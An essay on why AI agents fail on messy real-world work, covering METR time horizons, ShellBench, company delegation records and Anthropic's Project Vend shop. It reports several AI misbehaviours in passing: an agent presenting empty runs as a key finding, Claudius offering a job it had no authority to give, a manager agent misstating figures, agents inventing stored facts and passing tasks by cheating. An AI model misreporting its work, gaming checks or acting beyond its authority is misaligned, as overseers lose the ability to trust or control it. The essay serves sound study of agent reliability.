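Scout reads several finished attempts at the same task and picks the one most likely to be right, without repairing any of them. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% in the same role. In biology, which was not in Scout's training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. In software repair it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, which is only 1.2 points above the 76.8% that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached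 in single attempts.

Like any method that relies on second attempts, this works only where an agent can start again from the same place. Elsewhere the agent needs a warning before it acts. To test whether a model could give one, Zhao, Li and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asked whether the run could still succeed. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the doomed runs. Telling it the task's requirements raised the share it caught to 29%. It warned before the point of no return in fewer than 9% of failures.

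The improvement from stating the requirements makes sense, because a monitor can't detect violations of an instruction it hasn't been given. The improvement also suggests that monitoring will be weakest where the goal is unclear.

### Small steps and votes

Another approach is to expect errors from models and correct them before they can spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would have spoiled the result.

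The system used fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the reasoning behind them was often confused. It completed the whole puzzle without an error.

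Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. If the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, it is correct with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each move has a 99.9% chance of being correct and there is no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

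The experiment shows that accumulated errors do not set a fixed limit on what unreliable models can do, but it needed demanding conditions. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. Each model call received all the relevant information. The right answer was more likely than any particular wrong one, and the errors were mostly independent. When the researchers ran 10,000 sample steps twice, no step failed both times. They chose the puzzle to test execution alone, and acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve it.

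Voting among copies of the agent would not have helped the company that wanted a room for sixty people, because every copy would have read the same outdated calendar and chosen the same unavailable hall. Voting would also fail to catch any other error the copies share.

Working in isolated steps also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same method on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, explains that discarding the history stops old mistakes from causing new ones. But the history may also contain the only evidence that an earlier step was wrong, so an agent that never sees it cannot correct that step.

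### Training agents to recover

Developers can also try to teach recovery directly. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how well Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from errors by itself in simulated customer service and other tasks that required using software over a long conversation. An AI judge found errors in 84% of its runs. The model later corrected 19% of its wrong steps, and corrected every error in only 14% of the flawed runs.

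Their training method looks for places where several attempts at the same task began identically but had different results, or where one attempt looped. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The simulator returns to a state saved during the faulty attempt, and the agent continues from there with the hint. The hint is left out of the data used to update the agent, so the agent learns to make the correction without it.

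In one example, the trained agent entered a budget of 20,000 yuan in a field for dollars. It noticed the mistake in its next round of reasoning and replaced the figure with 2,857.14.

The method raised the overall score from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the share of wrong steps the model corrected was only about 2.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary training, and the share of flawed runs it fully corrected was 2.7 points higher. Much of the benefit came from the model making fewer errors. Recovery is evidently hard to teach, at least to a model of this size. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it suits software tools much better than negotiations with a hall manager.

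### Better records

An agent can recover only if it has an accurate record of what has happened. Saving the agent's state so that it can return to an earlier point is a common safeguard, but Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures they studied. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after going back.

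Recording where each stored fact came from looks more useful. They judged it the most direct remedy for 20 failures, more than any other safeguard, mostly because it would have blocked facts an agent had invented. Such a rule would have stopped the AI Village's agents from saving the 93 contacts as fact, since no agent could have named a source for them.

The best remedy depends on the task. When Song and Cai compared remedies, agents in the simulated household did best with more exploration or memory, while agents in customer service did best with stronger checking or no extra help. Memory helps an agent keep track of which rooms it has searched, but it does not help the agent decide whether a refund is within company policy.

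### Why checkable work is different

Mathematics is a nearly ideal setting for all of these remedies. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was verified by a proof checker, a program that tests whether every line follows logically from earlier lines.

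The checker catches an error whether or not the agent notices it. A long proof divides into smaller results that agents can prove and check separately, so a mistake in one need not spread to the others. A failed attempt uses computing time but changes nothing outside the computer, and ten thousand agents can fail repeatedly as long as one of them finds each missing piece. Developers can use the checker's verdicts to train the next model. The written proof also contains everything needed for the next step, whereas much of what matters about a hall may be known only to its manager.

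Software with good tests comes close to this, which helps explain why agents working on it fixed so many mistakes they had not noticed themselves. The venue booking is at the opposite end, because the agent got no reliable signal of whether it had succeeded.

Even a proof checker cannot confirm that the statement it verified is the one people cared about. Mathematicians can check that by reading a few lines, but someone who asks an agent to arrange a pleasant evening may not know exactly what they want until they see the room. Parts of messy work can still be made easier to check. If the company had told its agent that a booking counts only when the hall sends a reference number, the agent would have known on Wednesday that it had no booking.

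## What benchmarks show when tasks become messier

Proving a theorem and booking a hall differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of messiness. Benchmarks allow a closer comparison because every model attempts the same tasks. Messiness could lower every agent's success rate at a given date. It could also slow improvement from one generation of agents to the next, which would matter more for the dispute about friction.

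If horizons grew more slowly on messy work than on tidy work, the gap between the two would keep widening. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months on tidy work and every seven months on messy work. The ratio between them doubles about every 7.4 months, so a tenfold gap becomes a hundredfold gap in a little over two years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in a paper for METR. The method starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts do not distort much. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

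S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, T is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, an agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still counts as one-hour work. METR wants long tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An early error in such a task can affect later steps, but the task still has clear instructions and automatic scoring.

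The 2025 paper found that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's summary of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), said that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. It also said that they could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as the job of a remote executive assistant. Both remarks fit the idea of friction, but later results from repeated runs suggest that missing abilities explain more of the failures than the first remark implies.

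By 2026 the models had become too capable for the tasks to measure them well. In January METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass by cheating. A fair test needs these repairs, but confusing instructions are a normal part of office work, so clarifying them makes the test slightly less like the messy work in which friction arises.

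### Two early tests of messiness

To measure what their tidy tasks left out, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features of messy work, such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources, changing surroundings, and real-time coordination with others. Each task scored one point for every feature it had. Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than the length of the tasks predicted, by about eight percentage points for each additional feature.

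They then compared progress since 2023 on more and less messy tasks, separately for short and long tasks. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks but rose at a similar pace. This is the best early evidence that messiness makes agents less successful without slowing their improvement.

However, the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. The average task had about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. The comparison also uses human time to measure difficulty, which Fithian's later analysis found to be a poor measure for tasks of some lengths. A messy task may need skills that a tidy task of the same length does not, in which case part of the eight-point drop comes from agents lacking those skills.

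A follow-up in August 2025 looked at one feature of messy tasks, the lack of an automatic check. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but people who reviewed the work as a whole found none of it ready to merge. Common faults were missing tests, thin documentation and poor formatting. Even the code that passed the tests would have needed 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task.

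Both scores describe the same work, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the drop. In more than a third of cases, the agent solved the central problem but left small things undone. However, the study tested only one early-2025 model on a few tasks, so it cannot show whether the gap between the two scores has since narrowed.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that are more open-ended.

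The working-week horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports come from this update, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of the models that reached that horizon. The two figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes in the 2025 paper to 40 hours takes about five and a half doublings, and the reports are 20 months apart. That works out to one doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the seven-month pace in the 2025 paper.

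Agents did much worse on two tasks that called for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the turn towards creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

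These two results are good evidence that progress on checkable work has not fully carried over to judgement, but weaker evidence about friction. Scoring an argument involves no broken tools, late replies or outdated records. The model has the whole argument in front of it, so a failure looks like a missing ability. Designing an evaluation has more parts that can go wrong, but if friction were the cause of failure, some designs should have escaped it and been useful. Researchers who want to measure friction therefore need tasks in which each judgement is easy but the working conditions are messy.

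### How much the measurements can bear

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler rechecked both on 29 November, allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every model's horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. METR also leaves out the attempts in which people failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

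METR may also have distorted the trend if it assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, because the times on those tasks would be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its collection in January, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. Both the old and new collections consist of tidy tasks, so switching to messy ones could change the estimates even more. A stable doubling time on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence of the doubling time on office work.

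METR found that time horizons grew at similar exponential rates in other domains, though their lengths differed widely at any one date. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the agreement between domains proves little because the other benchmarks are unrealistic in the same way, many of their human completion times are guesses, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of these kinds of task. The objection is fair, since agreement among tidy benchmarks cannot show how agents perform on messy work.

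### Everyday chores in a cluttered workspace

The ShellBench benchmark is built around this kind of clutter. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presented its first results on 24 November 2026, from 53,100 runs by 12 models. A December revision, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), extends this to 84,600 runs by 19 models. The OpenClaw Foundation, which leads the project, also makes one of the five harnesses compared.

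The researchers began with more than ten million requests that people had made to AI assistants and agreed to share. They sorted similar requests into 233 groups and wrote a typical scenario for each. Developers turned some of these scenarios into 100 tasks, adding the files and applications a real user might have. The typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, including emails, receipts, spreadsheets, old versions of documents and sometimes a phishing message.

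An AI judge grades 90 of the tasks against a list of requirements, usually seven or eight per task, and ordinary code grades the rest. Some requirements concern correctness and others safety, such as withholding private information from a reply. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. The average over all models and harnesses was 42.9%.

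An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, so these scores are lower than the quality of the individual pieces of work would suggest. An agent that met each of seven or eight unrelated requirements 94% of the time would pass between 61% and 65% of tasks. The scores also depend on which tasks were chosen. Before accepting a task, reviewers looked at trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether it was fair and suitably difficult. The best agent's score of 62.5% therefore does not mean that it fails nearly four in ten of the chores people give it.

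### A dinner that almost everyone planned correctly

One ShellBench task resembles the venue booking. The user wants a restaurant that a whole group can reach and afford, with food that everyone can eat. A saved listing shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email confirms that someone has hired the whole restaurant that evening. Baan Thai has a table, but at a more distant branch. The agent must recommend a restaurant and name the files that support its conclusions about budget and timing.

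Koc and colleagues report that agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts despite the conflicting records. Yet only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed solely because the agent did not name the required files.

Outdated information is a standard example of friction, but it did almost no harm here because the agents could find the evidence against the old listing by reading the files in the workspace. In the venue booking, the manager had never written down the telephone booking, so an agent could not have found it by reading. ShellBench tests how agents cope with clutter much more than how they cope with missing information or people who do not reply.

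In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that omitted information accounted for 51% of failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information. In another task, the plan had to account for picking a child up from school, and 646 of 846 attempts did not meet this requirement.

Friction could explain a small lapse on an easy step, such as a forgotten file name, but it should spread such lapses across different steps. In the dinner task, most of them happened on the same step. This looks more like a habit, shared by most current models, of treating the evidence for an answer as optional. Developers could train models out of this habit, or a harness could compare the draft with the request before the agent finishes.

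Strict grading also explains part of the result. Many users would be happy with the right restaurant even without the file names. But an answer about a payment or an insurance claim may be unusable without that evidence.

### Repeated attempts

ShellBench gave every combination of model, harness and effort setting three attempts at each task. The table compares the results with those expected if each attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of passing.

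| | Passed all three | Passed one or two | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.8% | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| All models | 26.5% | 33.4% | 40.1% |
| Independent attempts at 62.5% | 24.4% | 70.3% | 5.3% |

On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed some tasks every time and failed others every time more often than it would have if its attempts were independent. About two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it never passed, and about a third were on tasks it passed only sometimes. The proportions were nearly the same for GPT-5 on METR's tidy tasks near its time horizon. If clutter mainly caused random failures, tasks with mixed results should account for a larger share of failures on ShellBench than on METR's tasks, but they don't. This is only weak evidence, because the two models and the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

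On METR's tasks, three failures in a row usually suggest that the agent cannot do some part of the work. Here, an agent can fail three times because it omits its sources, even though it is certainly able to type a file name. Errors by the AI judge can also make a consistent result look mixed. When people regraded 278 individual requirements without seeing the judge's verdicts, they agreed with it 89.9% of the time.

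Among the best models, the choice of harness, the software around the model, affected scores about as much as the choice of model. For the five highest-scoring models, switching harness changed a model's score by a median of 9.6 points, while switching model within one harness changed it by 7.9. Across 18 models, including much weaker ones, the median spread was 47.9 points between models and 8.3 between harnesses. Koc and colleagues caution that they picked the top five by score, which narrows the range between them, and that switching harness changes the instructions, tools and software all at once. The result still suggests that developers can gain several points on messy work with a leading model by changing only the harness.

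### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

Some agents completed the task but violated a safety requirement along the way. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check in November, and 17.1% did in December, when seven more models were included. Among attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% still violated a safety requirement.

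The safety failure rate could be too high, because when people regraded a sample of the judge's safety verdicts, they upheld 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. Seventeen failures are too few to estimate a corrected rate. ShellBench also does not measure how much harm a lapse would cause, and an agent can fail a safety requirement just by leaving out a warning.

Still, a user who looks only at the finished spreadsheet or reply would see nothing wrong in these cases. Checks will miss them unless they also cover the steps the agent took.

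### A lower level or a slower trend

There is good evidence that agents perform worse when tasks are messier. In the 2025 paper, agents did worse with each messy feature added, and reviewers rejected code that had passed its tests. ShellBench is weaker evidence than its headline suggests, because it has no tidy versions of its tasks to compare with the cluttered ones.

It is harder to judge whether messiness slows the trend. The 2025 comparison found no slowdown, but it covered mildly messy tasks and models that are now very old. ShellBench is too new to show a trend over time, but it includes successive models from one company, and two of the newer ones did worse at its chores than earlier versions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 54.7%, compared with 61.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

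Those averages combine three settings for reasoning effort, and the newer models fall furthest behind their predecessors at the lowest one. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4% of attempts, the best result in the study, compared with 64.3% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol still trailed its predecessor at that setting, passing 59.6% compared with 63.0%. Two pairs of models cannot establish a trend, partly because a company may design a new model to be cheaper or faster rather than better at every kind of task.

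*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark of practical work, shows slow but real progress. It sets agents 60 tasks, such as arranging a meeting over several rounds of email or finding contradictions in search results. The best overall score was 62.2% in the paper and has since risen to 67.2%. This five-point gain is hard to compare with a doubling of the time horizon, because a percentage score can't go above 100 while a time horizon has no upper limit. To compare the trends, researchers would need to know how long messy tasks take humans and how several generations of models perform on those same tasks.

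A few experiments vary one part of messiness while keeping the task the same. METR's follow-up changed how people scored the work. The study of 16 models added four hazards to their surroundings, which lowered their pass rate by 38.2 points. Both support a lower level of performance on messy work, but neither tests the trend, which would require comparing tidy and messy versions of the same tasks across successive generations of models.

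ShellBench's tasks would suit such a test. Researchers could make a second version of each workspace without the outdated files, and a third in which the request lists every requirement in a checklist. In the dinner task, removing the old listing could hardly help, since agents already chose the right restaurant in 98% of attempts. A checklist might prevent many of the 518 failures that occurred only because the agent did not name its sources. If later models improved at least as much on the original version as on the other two, the disadvantage from messiness would be holding steady or shrinking.

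## What records of real work show

Benchmark designers have to guess which features of real work to include. When a company gives its own work to agents, all of those features are present. During 2026, several AI companies began publishing how often their agents succeed.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which covers tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

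How often agents succeed depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

Agents also help researchers deal with broken tools, a classic form of friction. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI describes its employees' impression that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams had been holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead.

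### How OpenAI measured success

The September report describes the method, which OpenAI updated for November. An AI agent read the records of delegated work and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, without timing people on them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those out probably removes many of the messiest tasks, since a vague request often has no clear outcome. The published success rates may therefore be too high for research work as a whole.

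Researchers also changed what they delegated, which makes the rise since March harder to interpret. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of inference coding. A company that delegates only inference coding sees a success rate of 25%. If checks later make up 39% of the work, the rate rises to 46% although the agents have not improved. The September report shows that researchers did use agents much more for monitoring runs in August than in January.

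The bias could also run the other way. Researchers gave agents more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, and a harder mix would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could find out by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

If we take the four percentages at face value, we can use METR's curve to convert them into rough horizons. For the table below, we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and fit one curve to March and another to October.

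| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The bottom row lies far outside the lengths in the data, so it is little more than a guess, though the October figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam uses. Agents improved about as fast on long tasks that they usually fail as they did on METR's benchmark, but they seem to have become dependable on short tasks much more slowly. Friction would produce this pattern, because small troubles can spoil an easy job as well as a hard one, but so would a fixed share of requests that nobody could fulfil.

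### Work that still needs a person

Even successful agents often had help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Neither figure measures how much work the person did, which could have ranged from typing a single sentence to rewriting half of the program.

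Staff at Epoch AI, a research group, grade an agent's work on a task against the requirements they would set for an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent completely. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

One of GPT-6 Astra's errors looks like friction. It was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. The wrong limit was a minor mistake that was easy to fix, and the agent already had evidence of it.

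Other errors look more like missing abilities. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

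No model passed partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes every task that models master, models will always fail the ones that remain. The average score is a better measure of progress, but a client or employer may have no use for work that meets 82% of the requirements.

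Agents succeed even less often when their work is held to paying clients' standards. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. At first, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Many of these projects need design or animation skills that agents may lack, so most of the failures are probably weak evidence about friction.

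### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the companies' records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Naam uses a model's score to estimate the time horizon METR would measure. For the models the companies were using, the estimated 80% horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The larger ratio of 133 is based instead on the best model available on 1 September. The original *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

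Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the index might be a poor basis for the comparison. Converting between scales adds error, but a large gap remains without the conversion. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table above. That comparison is also rough, because METR cannot reliably measure horizons this long.

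Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. This could explain why the best benchmark results exceed OpenAI's experience at work, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares models of the same strength. Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, so the share doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds unaided. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI and urges it to publish more.

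The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. METR tries to remove broken tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that the available data cannot show. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. An agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve with b = 1, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length and shrinks a 33-fold gap to about eightfold. If 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have to complete every possible one to reach 80%.

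Nobody has published how often human researchers succeed at the same delegated tasks, so it is unclear how many of the tasks are impossible. The companies and METR may also count hours differently. If the companies estimated times for experienced staff instead of METR's newcomers, the tenfold difference that Wiblin suggests would explain much of the gap. The records show that agents are less dependable at work than on benchmarks, but part of the 33-fold ratio may come from impossible requests and different ways of counting hours, and the rest from friction and missing abilities.

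### How unreliable agents can speed up research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, found evidence of faster progress. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

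Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Including unreleased models also affects the figure, and Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

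METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and much of it is not public.

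In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result, and does the whole task personally if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the researcher would spend just under two hours per task on average. If the request and the check took 83 minutes, delegation would save no time. The benefit therefore depends on how quickly a person can check the work, and a program with tests is easier to check than a research idea.

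A small experiment gives more direct evidence of the speed-up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is very easy to check.

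OpenAI's staff seem to value their agents highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop".

### A shop run by an agent

An experiment with an office shop shows in more detail how small lapses add up. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web for products and email Andon Labs staff when the shop needed restocking.

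Most of the mistakes in this first trial, called Project Vend, were small. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola that staff could take free from a nearby fridge. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had quoted a price without looking up what they cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

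Claudius also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, though they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to end discounts but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money during the trial. Losses from unrelated errors still accumulated, because each sale below cost left less money for the next order.

For the second trial, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rebuilt the harness. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It also had software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and links that let it collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions told it to research a product's price and delivery time before making a customer an offer. Prices went up and waits became longer,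 but both were more realistic.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, and compares them to the procedures that stop an office from repeating its mistakes. The checks also resemble Wayne's remedies for friction in human teams. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions changed together, and Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

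Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. In one message it misstated the shortfall against its sales target by $64. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots. A separate agent for designing merchandise worked better, partly because it had a distinct job.

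The second trial's remaining failures mostly involved requests that an experienced shopkeeper would have questioned:

- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage.
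- During a vote on a name for the manager agent, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius accepted this and eventually declared an employee named Mihir the actual chief executive.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training Claude to be helpful, which led it to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the discounts, the refunds and the success of some of the tricks all have the same cause and shouldn't be called friction. The missing cost figures and unchecked delivery times are better examples of friction, and Anthropic largely fixed those with ordinary tools. The employees who set out to trick Claudius also added the kind of difficulties that Watts expects from an enemy.

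### The simulated version

Andon Labs had already built a simulation of the same job, in which nobody plays tricks for fun. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave agents $500 and a vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agents had to order stock, set prices and keep track of deliveries, each a simple task, over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model failed badly in some runs.

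A typical collapse began with a misread delivery date. In one run, the agent assumed that its goods had arrived when they were still on the way, and failed to restock the machine. It decided that the business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such collapses happened and when the agent's memory filled up. The same model could do well in one run and collapse in another, which is what friction combined with poor recovery would produce.

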